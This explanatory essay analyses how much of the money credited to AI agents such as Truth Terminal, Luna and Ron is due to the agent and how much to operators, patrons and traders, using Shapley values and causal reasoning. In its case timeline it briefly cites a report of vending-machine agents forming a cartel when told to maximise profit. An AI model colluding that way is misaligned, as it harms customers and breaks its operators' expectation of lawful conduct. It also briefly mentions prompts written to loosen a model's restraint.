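# How Much of the Money Earned by AI Agents Is Due to the Agent and How Much to People

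## What counts as an AI agent's earnings and where people come in

Press reports at one time attributed roughly $40 million to the crypto wallet of Truth Terminal, a chatbot on the social network X. It is not obvious who earned the money. The artist Andy Ayrey built the bot, which wrote the posts. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) recount in *Truth Terminal* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, and that an anonymous developer later created GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency whose price rose sharply. Strangers sent the wallet other tokens, and traders bid up the prices.

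Scholarly accounts of the episode credit different actors. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes the agent raising the value of its tokens to over $1 million through promotion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an anonymous user creating the coin, the bot endorsing it, and a community of traders hyping it and putting money in. Both accounts are true, but the second includes more of the causes. Many claims that an AI agent made money likewise give the sum but name only some, or none, of the people who helped produce it.

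An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, email or a payment account, to take many steps towards a goal. For example, it might find a supplier, write to it, place an order and then change the price on the till. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

The operator is the person or company that sets up an agent, pays for it and is legally responsible for it. A language model cannot sign a lease or open an ordinary bank account in its own name, so an agent with a bank balance has an operator, and the balance normally belongs to the operator by law. The setup is everything the operator supplies before the run: accounts, legal identity, capital, tools, instructions and sometimes a working product. The setup for Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent named Luna, included $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at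 $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

A patron is someone who gives an agent money without buying a product or service at its market value. A single payment can make someone both a customer and a patron. Someone who pays an agent $50 for a mug that sells elsewhere for $10 is a customer for $10 and a patron for the other $40. Someone who pays $10 for the mug only because it is funny to buy one from an AI is still a customer, though the agent's skill as a shopkeeper may have had little to do with the sale.

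### Five figures that pass for earnings

Suppose an agent runs a website that sells printable hiking maps. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Figure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Money or tokens from patrons | A fan of the agent's posts sends it $5,000. |
| Sales revenue | What customers pay, before any costs | Customers buy $3,000 worth of maps in a month. |
| Profit | Revenue minus all costs, including computing | After $700 for advertising, $150 for fees and hosting and $1,900 for computing, $250 remains. |
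| Market price of tokens held | Units held, times the last traded price | Strangers send the agent 10 million joke tokens that last traded at 10 cents, so its wallet shows $1 million. |
| Money that could be withdrawn | What a sale of the holdings would bring in | The operator sells all the tokens, the price collapses on the way down, and $20,000 arrives. |

A headline writer could justify reporting that this agent "made" either $1 million or $250. Starting capital can also be mistaken for earnings. An agent that receives $1,000 from its operator and ends with $900 has lost $100.

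An AI agent's profit depends on the cost of the computing that runs its model, which is roughly the agent's wage bill. A report that gives only revenue leaves this cost out. *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026) describes Ron, an agent that Robbie Houston, who works in operations and does not write code, set up with the agent software OpenClaw. The headline figure is $8,374 a month after 13 days. This is recurring revenue, the monthly total that current subscribers have signed up to pay, rather than money collected over a month. Subtracting about $600 a month for servers and $2,000 for computing leaves some $5,800, but the listed costs do not include Houston's own hours.

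A token's market capitalisation is its last price multiplied by the number of units in circulation, so it measures the combined paper value of all holders' units. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied agents that present themselves as investors in decentralised finance, which is trading and lending on public blockchains without a bank in between. The token of one such agent, Axelrod, reached a peak market capitalisation of $22.7 million, while the funds the agent managed peaked at $2,244.

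Even when an agent does hold tokens, it can sell only a few of them at the quoted price. The paper value of q units at a last price of p is q × p, which assumes that every unit sells at p. In a thin market, each sale pushes the price down. A holder who sells in batches q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, at falling prices p₁, p₂, p₃, receives q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …, which can be a small part of q × p. This problem affects the agents that Yu and colleagues examined, because small tokens with market capitalisations under $10 million dominated their portfolios, and an agent's own trades move the price in markets that shallow.

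Yu and colleagues split gains into realised gains (the sale price minus the purchase price, for tokens the holder has sold) and unrealised gains (the market value of the remaining tokens minus what they cost). This is the right way to separate money from paper wealth. But because they use daily wallet balances, they can't tell a purchase from a gift, and they count any token that arrives in a wallet as bought at that day's price. A donation therefore looks like an investment the agent chose to make, and any later rise in its price looks like good judgement.

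Ayrey sold most of the wallet's donated FARTCOIN, another joke token, in a private deal to avoid crashing the market, according to Vasileva in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Yu and colleagues list only $17,485 under management for Truth Terminal on 30 November 2025. That figure and the $40 million may well cover different wallets, so the difference between them can't be read as a loss. Such totals are hard to interpret without knowing which wallets they include and on what date.

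### What people contribute

The most obvious contribution people make is money, which comes from patrons or from the operator. The operator's capital pays for stock, advertising and the agent's mistakes. The operator put in $100 in the HustleGPT experiment of 2023, while Luna's operators put in $100,000.

Amplification is attention that people bring to an agent, for example through an investor's posts, the operator's own audience or the press. The Information reported that Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen began to chat with it in public. Houston found Ron's customers by posting videos to his TikTok account. Attention can raise all five figures above because it brings in gifts and buyers and raises the price of tokens. It also leads to more attention, since a news story about an AI that makes money is free advertising for that AI.

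Setup is a contribution too, and its size varies widely. An agent that takes over a furnished shop has an easier task than one that starts with an empty browser window and must find something to sell. An intervention is a human action during the run that steers the agent, approves a step or repairs a mistake. It differs from setup only in timing. For example, opening a payment account the day before launch is setup, but persuading the payment company to unfreeze it a week later is an intervention. A claim of "no human intervention" can therefore be true even if the operator worked hard for a month before the run.

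Finally, people do physical and sales work, such as carrying boxes, standing at the counter and persuading hesitant buyers. Andon Market has two human employees. Its parent company, Andon Labs, tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents choose the machines' stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs may help with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee.

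The fee an agent pays for human help affects how much of its profit is due to the agent. If it pays the going rate, its profit is what remains after the cost of that labour, just as a shop owner's profit is what remains after paying the shelf-stacker. But when people work for free or for less than the going rate, part of the profit comes from labour the agent did not pay for, and its accounts will not show this.

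Some of these contributions are much better recorded than others. A gift of cryptocurrency appears on a public ledger. Write-ups usually mention starting capital, often because a small sum makes the result more impressive. They tend to leave out attention, unpaid hours and small interventions, such as completing a login, rewording an email or spending an afternoon finding out why payments had stopped. Nobody invoices for this work, and an operator who wants to show off an agent has little reason to log it.

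Public ledgers record that a transaction took place, but not who started it. Even for projects with public wallet addresses, Yu and colleagues could not verify whether the software executed trades by itself or a person signed them by hand. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says that Ayrey may control the agent's wallets and all the activity in them.

Accounts of an agent's earnings can also leave out people's physical work, even when it is documented. Fortune (2026) described the vending machine at the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". But according to Anthropic's instructions to the agent, quoted in *Project Vend*, people at Andon Labs will restock the machine at an hourly rate. Fortune may have meant only that the agent made the business decisions, which is a fair but much narrower claim.

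### The main cases, 2023 to December 2026

- Early 2023: HustleGPT. A user gives the language model GPT-4 a budget of $100, tells it to make as much money as possible and acts as its hands.
- July 2024: Andreessen sends Truth Terminal its bitcoin, by the dating of Arkham (2024), a firm that tracks crypto wallets.
- October 2024: GOAT appears, and on the 20th Truth Terminal becomes a millionaire on paper, as Lazar (2024) relates in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*. A wave of crypto trading agents starts in the same season.
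- Spring 2025: In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small office shop. Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, raise money for charity.
- December 2025: Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal try an agent-run kiosk in the newspaper's offices. It starts with $1,000 and ends in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.
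- March 2026: Houston gives Ron $100 and a target of $20,000.
- Spring 2026: Andon Market opens, with Luna as manager.
- 30 November 2026: Fifteen online businesses launch in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which agents choose their own business ideas and compete for real profit. It lasts 77 hours and allows no human help, as Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

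The evidence for these cases varies in quality. Information about gifts, tokens and founder-led online businesses comes largely from the people involved and from the press, so it is stronger on the sums than on who did what. Companies that run shops publish far more about the setup, though they also choose what to publish. Trials that forbid human help come closest to isolating the agent's contribution, but they are short and cover few businesses. All of this evidence is affected by selection, because people seldom write about agents that earned nothing. Experiments that remove one human contribution at a time, while keeping the rest, could show how much each was worth.

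## What it means to credit an agent with part of the money

Suppose an agent and a person run an online shop together and make $1,000 in a month. Someone who asks how much of the money is due to the agent could be asking any of three questions:

- What would the agent have earned alone?
- How much less would the shop have made without the agent?
- What share of the $1,000 is fairly the agent's?

An enthusiast and a sceptic can quote very different figures for the same shop and both be right, because they are answering different questions.

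In this section, v(agent, human) is the money the two make together, v(agent) is what the agent makes without the human, and v(human) is what the human makes without the agent. Game theorists call v a characteristic function. Lloyd Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) defines it as the amount that each group of players can be sure of winning, whatever everyone else does.

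"Without the human" here means that the agent starts from a stated setup and that afterwards nobody on the operator's side steers it, promotes it or gives it money. There is still an operator, since somebody has to hold the bank account. So v(agent) is the agent's autonomous earnings, and v(human) is what the human earns from the same setup with no agent.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented. The agent can design products and build the shop but attracts no visitors. The human has an audience but little time to make anything to sell.

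| Who takes part | Profit in the month |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0 |
| Agent alone | $0 |
| Human alone | $200 |
| Both | $1,000 |

The agent's autonomous earnings are v(agent) = $0.

A contributor's marginal contribution is how much earnings fall when that contributor leaves and everything else stays the same. For the agent, this is v(agent, human) − v(human) = $1,000 − $200 = $800. For the human, it is v(agent, human) − v(agent) = $1,000 − $0 = $1,000. The two add up to $1,800, although the shop made only $1,000.

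Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls the same quantity counterfactual impact, and argues that it leads to paradoxes when several parties contribute to one result. Sempere's preferred alternative is a method that Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join the business one at a time, in a random order. Credit each of them with the amount by which the total rises when they join, then take the average over all possible orders. Two contributors can join in only two orders:

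| Order of joining | Agent adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then human | $0 − $0 = $0 | $1,000 − $0 = $1,000 |
| Human, then agent | $1,000 − $200 = $800 | $200 − $0 = $200 |
| Average | $400 | $600 |

The agent's Shapley share is $400 and the human's is $600. Shapley shares always add up to the total, because the amounts that the participants add in each order do too.

Working separately, the two would make $0 and $200. Together they make $800 more, which the Shapley method splits evenly. Each marginal contribution includes the whole $800, so adding the two contributions counts it twice.

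For larger groups, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where φᵢ is contributor i's share, n is the number of contributors, and the sum runs over every group S that includes i. The first bracket is the probability that the members of S other than i join before i and everyone else joins after. With two contributors both weights are ½, so the agent gets ½ × ($0 − $0) + ½ × ($1,000 − $200) = $400, as before.

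All of this assumes that v measures profit. If the figures in the first table were revenue, and running the agent cost $300 a month in computing, the agent alone would lose $300 and the pair would make $700. The agent's marginal contribution would then be $500 and its Shapley share only $100, while the human's share would still be $600. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes Shapley credit for teams of AI agents and uses net figures because an agent that does good work at great expense shouldn't get full credit for it.

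### Why there is no single correct percentage

The agent's three figures are 0%, 80% and 40% of the $1,000. There may be no true figure when contributors need each other.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink get 12 cases per 100,000 person-years, people who only drink get 3, and people who only smoke get 4. Without smoking, the first group would have had 9 fewer cases, so smoking accounts for 75% of them. Without drinking, it would have had 8 fewer, so drinking accounts for 67%. The percentages add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are counted under each. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum has no upper limit, since a case is counted again for every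 further cause it depends on.

The purest case of this is when nobody can earn anything without everybody else. Each person's marginal contribution is then the entire payoff, so it is impossible to pay everyone that amount, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show in *The Shapley Value*, the slides for their game theory course.

Counting how much the agent and the people each did doesn't help us divide the credit. The geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 essay). If two men both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin concludes that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if those causes act independently.

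The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this problem central to their theory of the firm in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In what they call team production, several people's resources go into a product that is not a sum of separate outputs. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks, and no one can tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much either man added. Their solution is to have someone watch the workers' effort and keep whatever remains after paying them, which gives that person a reason to watch carefully.

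A log of every action can substitute for a boss watching the work, but it doesn't settle how much credit the AI agent and the people each deserve. It might show 4,000 actions by the agent and six by the operator, but one of those six might be an instruction to switch from selling mugs to selling maps. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on work that people and AI do together, argues that records of the process show where the AI had influence but cannot determine whether that influence should reduce a person's professional credit.

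The Shapley method settles how to divide the money only for people who accept its premises. Shapley proved that it is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total, and someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Contributors in identical positions get equal shares. If the same people run two separate ventures, each person's share of the combined profit is the sum of their shares in the two. These properties are reasonable for a rule about dividing money, but they are not facts about who caused what, and they have some odd consequences.

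The Shapley value rewards ownership as well as work. In Shapley's own example, a landlord owns a cornfield but does no work, and peasants work the field but own no land. If there are three peasants and each adds $100 to the value of the crop, the landlord gets $150 and each peasant gets $50. An operator who supplies an agent's accounts and capital but does no further work is much like this landlord. Whether half the credit is too much for supplying these things is a moral question that we can't settle with the formula.

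The agent's share also depends on how we count the people. Suppose the human in the worked example is really two people, one with the payment accounts and one with the audience, and neither is useful to the shop without the other. The agent now adds something only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share is $800 ÷ 3, or about $267. With one person it was $400, though nothing about the agent or the shop has changed. The agent's autonomous earnings are still $0, and its marginal contribution is still $800.

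Bargaining doesn't produce a unique split either. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) describes the core of a game as the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve upon. In the worked example, the human would reject anything under $200 and the agent's owner would accept $0 or more, so every split that gives the agent between $0 and $800 is in the core.

Whether the agent or the person seems to matter more can depend on what an observer compares. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow legs only if fed yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white will attribute it to diet. Similarly, someone who watches ten operators use the same model will conclude that success depends on the operator,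 and someone who watches one operator try ten models will conclude that it depends on the model.

### A signature can be indispensable and cheap to replace

Suppose an agent does all the work of a business, but the payment company will not release any money until a person signs a form. Neither would make any money alone, but together they make $1,000. Each has a marginal contribution of $1,000 and a Shapley share of $500. This seems far too generous to the signer, who spent five minutes on the form.

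The calculation does not account for other people who could have signed. Shapley studied a market with this structure, in which a left glove and a right glove are worth $1 as a pair and nothing separately. If one player holds a left glove and eight players each hold a right glove, the first gets 88.9 cents and the others get about 1.4 cents each.

Suppose the agent is the lone player and eight willing signers are the others. The agent adds the full $1,000 unless it joins first of the nine, so its share is 8/9 of $1,000, or $889. Each signer adds something only by joining second, straight after the agent. The chance of that is 1/9 × 1/8 = 1/72, so each signer's share is $14. The marginal contribution of any one signer falls from $1,000 to zero, because another would step in. But a signature is just as necessary as before, because the shop makes nothing if all eight people refuse.

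So "remove the human" can mean two things. Removing a particular person shows how hard that person is to replace, while removing everyone who could play the role shows whether the business needs the role at all. A claim that an agent "could not have done it without" its operator may be true only in the second sense. (Some signatures do cost more than five minutes. One that makes the signer liable for the agent's debts is a real contribution of risk.)

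The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a similar distinction between necessary and sufficient causes. A necessary cause is one without which the result would not have happened. A sufficient cause is one that would produce the result if we added it to a situation where both were absent. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) applies this to a fire started by striking a match. The match and the oxygen in the room were equally necessary. But striking a match in an ordinary room will very probably start a fire, because oxygen is nearly always present, while adding oxygen to a room without any rarely will, because people seldom strike matches. The probability that each factor is sufficient is roughly the probability that the other is already present.

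In the signature case, the agent makes the difference because a signer is necessary but easy to find. In other cases, the person's contribution is harder to find than the agent's. Anyone with a credit card can rent a capable language model, while very few people have half a million followers. If a business needs both, adding the followers is much more likely to produce the money than adding the agent.

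### Human founders rely on other people too

One might object that no human entrepreneur could pass the v(agent) test. Founders take investors' money, hire staff and seek press coverage, and we still say that they built their companies. The economist Herbert Simon made a much broader version of this point in an essay that a blog reposted as *ubi and flat tax* (2010). Simon compared the richest nations with the poorest and estimated that social capital, which belongs jointly to the whole society, produces about 90% of income in wealthy countries. On that view, most of what any founder earns is due to other people.

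I think this objection is right about absolute claims and wrong about comparisons.

Nobody earns anything in isolation, so we would learn nothing from finding that an agent earned $0 without a bank account, customers or contract law. But the background that Simon describes is available to everyone who starts a business in the same country, so it can't explain why one business does better than another. A fair test gives an agent what an ordinary founder would have, such as a legal identity, a payment account, and labour and advertising at normal prices. Andon Market's agent can still be credited even though the shop has hired staff, as long as the shop's accounts include their wages.

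Founders also usually have to win the help they get. A founder who persuades an investor has shown an ability that will help in the next venture. If an agent's operator arranged the money before the run began, the money is evidence of the operator's ability to raise funds. People do give founders less credit when they did not have to win the help. Few would call someone self-made who started with a parent's fortune and sold mostly to the parent's friends.

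### Help the agent obtained and help people gave it

The agent's share of the credit therefore depends partly on why people helped. An agent obtains help when people accept its offer on its merits, as when it pays a courier the going rate. If people help because the agent is an AI experiment, for example by sending it money to see what it will do, they are giving it help.

Agents can now pay people for a good deal of help. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where agents search people's profiles by skill, location and price, post tasks, and pay when the work is done. The platform reports more than 776,000 sign-ups. The jobs in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed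 that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

A useful test is whether an unknown human who made the same offer would have got the same help on the same terms. The courier passes easily, but a designer who charges less because the client is an AI does not.

The label people put on a payment is a poor guide to what it was for. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), a man gave a company the names of potential customers, and the company sent him a Cadillac in return. The Tax Court found that the car was not a gift, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the finding stand. By the same reasoning, a "donation" to an agent that has just done useful work for the donor may really be payment for that work.

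Several kinds of case are hard to classify:

- An agent writes posts so entertaining that strangers send it money. A busker earns a living this way, and writing entertaining posts is a skill. But if the same posts from a human would have earned nothing, much of the money was for the novelty.
- An agent advertises its shop as the first one that an AI runs. Choosing that slogan may be good marketing, and the agent deserves some credit for it, but the slogan will be worth less to the thousandth such shop.
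- A supplier answers an agent's email because a famous AI company's name is in the signature. The agent wrote the email, but the reputation is part of the setup.
- An agent hires a person through RentAHuman with its operator's money. JURIST notes that these agents usually work for a company or developer. The agent made the offer, but the operator supplied the capital, and if the business never earns back the wages then the operator has subsidised it.

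None of these questions has a clear answer. It is usually better to report the amount and the circumstances than to assign the money to a single category.

### Which question predicts earnings with less human help

The three figures are useful for different purposes. A Shapley share is a way to divide money or credit after the fact, but it is a bad guide to decisions, even for the human in the worked example. Suppose a company offers to rent out the agent for $500 a month. The right number for this decision is the agent's marginal contribution of $800, so renting it would leave the human $300 better off. Someone who compared the price with the agent's $400 Shapley share would wrongly turn the deal down.

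But the marginal contribution is of little use for predicting what happens when people do less. The agent's $800 depends on the human being there with an audience. Predicting what agents could earn with less human help requires knowing what the agent earns alone, from a stated setup. In the worked example, it earns $0 alone, however valuable it is as an assistant.

An agent's past success is also weaker evidence of its future earnings than it appears. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, observes that necessity concerns a particular event, while sufficiency concerns the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another. In Pearl's example, someone shoots and kills a person from 1,000 metres away. The shot was necessary for that death, but most shots from that distance miss. Likewise, an agent that made a fortune on one trade may have been necessary to the profit, but most agents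 making similar trades may still lose money. Forecasting those earnings requires estimating the general tendency from many runs, including the failures.

Autonomous earnings of $0 can be misleading if a single small obstacle causes them. Suppose two shops both have the figures in the worked example, and therefore the same autonomous earnings, marginal contributions and Shapley shares. In the first, the agent needs the human only to pass an identity check, which takes five minutes. In the second, the human spends three hours a day persuading hesitant buyers. If the human in each shop cut back to five minutes a month, the first shop would carry on as before and the second would lose most of its sales. Moving the identity check into the setup would raise the first agent's autonomous earnings from $0 to as much as $1,000 without any improvement in the agent.

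It is best to measure what the agent earns at several levels of human help, from full support to none, and to state exactly what each level includes. A typical case report gives only one of these numbers, v(agent, human). Measuring the rest would require experiments with separate arms for each kind of help.

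## Gifts and tokens: Truth Terminal and the AI Village fundraiser

By January 2025 Truth Terminal's wallet was worth tens of millions of dollars on paper, although the bot had no product. The money came from gifts and their later rise in price. The agents in the AI Village also relied on gifts, raising about $2,000 for charity in spring 2025. In both cases people knew that an AI was asking, so the sums reflect curiosity about AI as well as the agents' skill.

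### How Ayrey made the bot

Truth Terminal grew out of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. Ayrey wrote prompts that loosened the model's usual restraint, and in March 2024 he opened a website, Infinite Backrooms, where the two copies talked to each other continuously. In one conversation they invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about it with the help of another copy of Claude, according to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a chronology on the forum LessWrong.

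Ayrey then picked about 500 of the strangest conversations, plus the paper, and used them to fine-tune (further train) Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. He had wanted a copy of himself that could keep Claude company, but Pirate Wires reports that a mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The model came out crude, needy and often funny. The personality that later attracted the money therefore came partly from Ayrey's own chat history and partly from a coding mistake.

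The bot's account on X opened on 17 June 2024, by the dating of Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

### The grant of July 2024

Ayrey posted an image of what the bot said it would do with $5 million. This caught Andreessen's attention, according to the LessWrong chronology, and on 8 July he posted on X calling for someone to "free" the bot. In the public negotiation that followed, the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to its model and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security (Squiffs, *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*). It also asked for its own processor and a token of appreciation for its creator (DL News, *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*). Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July.

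The bot had been posting as if it owned a bitcoin wallet, but it had none until Ayrey made one. Andreessen tells this story in a podcast with Ben Horowitz, his partner in the venture capital firm a16z. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) translates the podcast. Conor Grogan of the crypto exchange Coinbase also offered to help with a secure wallet, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

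Andreessen says that the bot's first purchase was a tool for generating images, which Ayrey built for $1,000. Ayrey received the payment and also controlled the wallet it came from, so the deal is poor evidence that the bot could buy things at a sensible price.

During the negotiation, the bot had also pitched its own token, which only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Users sent the bot messages in the hope of qualifying. Squiffs writes that this interest slowly faded until GOAT appeared in October.

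### One night in October

The LessWrong chronology gives the times at which GOAT and the bot came together:

- 10 October, 10:11 pm: The bot posts about a fictional species, Goatseus Maximus.
- 11:17 pm: A user shows the bot a newly created coin of that name, GOAT.
- 11 October, 1:16 am: Ayrey asks the bot whether it endorses the coin and would buy any.
- 1:28 am: The bot endorses it.

The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, while Squiffs wrote that traders who already owned GOAT coaxed it into discussing the coin. If the chronology is right, Ayrey's question came twelve minutes before the endorsement. The question left the bot free to answer no, but a language model that has posted about goatse for three months is likely to say yes to a coin named after its own joke.

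GOAT started on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin in a few clicks. The table shows GOAT's market capitalisation alongside what people were doing at the time.

| Date in October 2024 | Market capitalisation | What people had done |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | $4,000 to $5,000 | Someone created the coin. |
| Next few days | $19 million | Holders urged the bot to post about it. |
| 14th | $150 million | Traders hailed it as a coin made by an AI. |
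| 15th to 17th | Up to $300 million | A post about the bot went viral on X on the 15th. |
| About the 23rd | $725 million | Andreessen and Horowitz released their podcast. |

The viral post, from an account known for alarming claims about AI, said that Andreessen had sent an AI money to help it escape and that the AI had now spawned a cryptocurrency. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value by the end of that day, as people who had misread the post repeated that the bot had created the coin. Some buyers were therefore paying for a coin they wrongly believed the bot had created. Ayrey corrected the claim on X.

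In the podcast, Andreessen called the episode perhaps the first time AI and crypto converged. GOAT rose another 75% in the 24 hours after the podcast's release, and The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* suggests the podcast may have been a cause. Andreessen said he owned no GOAT. The token later peaked at about $1.3 billion.

### Strangers fill the wallet

Someone persuaded the bot to give out a wallet address for Solana, the blockchain on which GOAT trades, and traders sent it nearly two million GOAT. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that within two weeks the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard because anyone who looked at it would see the names of the coins inside. Promoters could add their coins almost for free.

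The senders were therefore more like advertisers than admirers. If they had paid dollars for a mention, the payments would count as revenue from advertising sales. But they sent coins that they could create at will, and the bot owed them nothing in return.

One of these coins, SCOOP, was briefly the wallet's largest holding. Fans searched the logs of the two Claudes and found a sketch of the coin, with half of the supply going to its imaginary founder. They created it and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The bot did nothing to get the tokens, and its only link to the coin was that it descended from the models in the logs. The tokens were valued at over $7 million that morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

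Fartcoin, a coin inspired by the bot's posts, did much better and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. CryptoRank valued the wallet at $43 million on paper around that time, probably close to its peak.

### Who controls the holdings

Truth Terminal could not sign a transaction. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey announced in October 2024 that he managed its wallet, would hand it over to a trust or similar entity, and would not touch the holdings until a transparent process existed. Ayrey himself had received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts, more than half as much as the nearly two million given to the bot.

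In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to manage the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he and a finance committee also agreed the private Fartcoin sale, which went through on 21 January. The anonymous buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, turning money back into paper wealth. People made all of these decisions, which were the ones that required financial judgement.

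The foundation can make contracts on the bot's behalf through human custodians. Ayrey describes it as a short-term arrangement and hopes Truth Terminal will eventually become an autonomous entity. The current value of the holdings is uncertain, since the $17,485 that Yu and colleagues list may not cover every wallet.

### Where the $43 million came from

| Part | Size | Human acts it depended on |
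|---|---|---|
| Grant | About $50,000 in bitcoin, or 0.1% of $43 million | Andreessen sent the money to a wallet that Ayrey had made. |
| Unsolicited tokens, at their value on arrival | Unknown, probably small | Strangers created coins and sent them. |
| Price gains | Nearly all the rest | Traders bought the same coins at higher prices. |

Gifts of tokens such as GOAT could be worth very little when they arrived. Truth Terminal's wallet held just over $500,000 when GOAT's market capitalisation was a little under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. If nearly all of that was GOAT, the bot owned about 0.17% of the supply, which would have been worth about $8 at the launch capitalisation of $5,000.

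The traders probably sent the tokens somewhat later, at a higher price. Blockworks wrote later in October that GOAT had risen sixteenfold in under two weeks. If we count that rise from the day of the gift, one-sixteenth of the holding's new value, or about 6%, was the gift and the rest was price gain.

On these figures, publicity can be worth far more than a gift. A 75% rise to $725 million adds about $310 million to GOAT's market capitalisation, and the bot's 0.17% share of that is a little over $500,000. If the podcast caused the whole rise, Andreessen added about ten times as much to the bot's wallet, on paper, by talking about the bot for an hour or so as he had by giving it money.

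Still, without the bot's posts there would have been no grant, no GOAT and no Fartcoin. Most of the total depended on both the writing and the human acts, so nearly all of it could be credited to either one, as with the marginal contributions in the previous section.

### What the bot wrote and what Ayrey chose

Ayrey controls the X account. According to DL News, he says he monitors the posts in case he needs to stop something racist, and has deleted only two, both showing the original goatse picture. This suggests that he rarely intervenes in what the account posts.

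Ayrey described a larger role in an interview with Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, which Ayrey calls branches. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among them, picked out the salient parts and worked his way towards novelty. Because this selection happens before anything is published, it leaves no weak versions to delete afterwards.

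Choosing among a model's drafts can make a large difference to quality. Suppose that one in ten drafts is funny. If the operator posts the first draft every time, 10% of the posts will be funny. If the operator reads ten drafts and posts the best, the chance that at least one is funny is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model wrote every word in both cases. It is unclear how often Ayrey chose posts this way, so we can't tell how much of the account's humour came from his taste.

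The best candidates for unprompted work are the name Goatseus Maximus, which the bot posted about an hour before anyone showed it the coin, and the bot's long list of things to spend money on. Even these may not have been fully unprompted, because the bot read people's replies and its later posts depended on them. By October the replies were full of coin promotion, and Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". The bot once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to limit its dealings with crypto traders.

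### Did Andreessen fund a man or a bot?

The crypto news site Protos treats the popular version of the story as fake news. According to its article *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), Andreessen knew he was funding Ayrey, who owned the bot and could rewrite its code or switch it off. Protos claims both men then played up the bot's autonomy because it made a good story.

Andreessen concedes in the podcast that sending the money to the bot amounted to sending it to Ayrey, though he insists that he negotiated with the bot. In his public statement in October, he called the money a research grant and named both Ayrey and the bot as recipients. He also says that he and his firm had been making small research grants to people who experiment with language models in this way. Ayrey fit that description, so he might have received a grant even with a much less interesting bot.

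The market's behaviour after GOAT also supports the sceptics. Trevor McFedries, who had co-created the popular virtual influencer Lil Miquela, launched an agent named Flavia that October. The Defiant reports that Flavia's token reached a market capitalisation of $68 million within 24 hours, although the agent had posted only twice. Traders were betting on McFedries's reputation and on a repeat of GOAT, since two posts can hardly have won them over.

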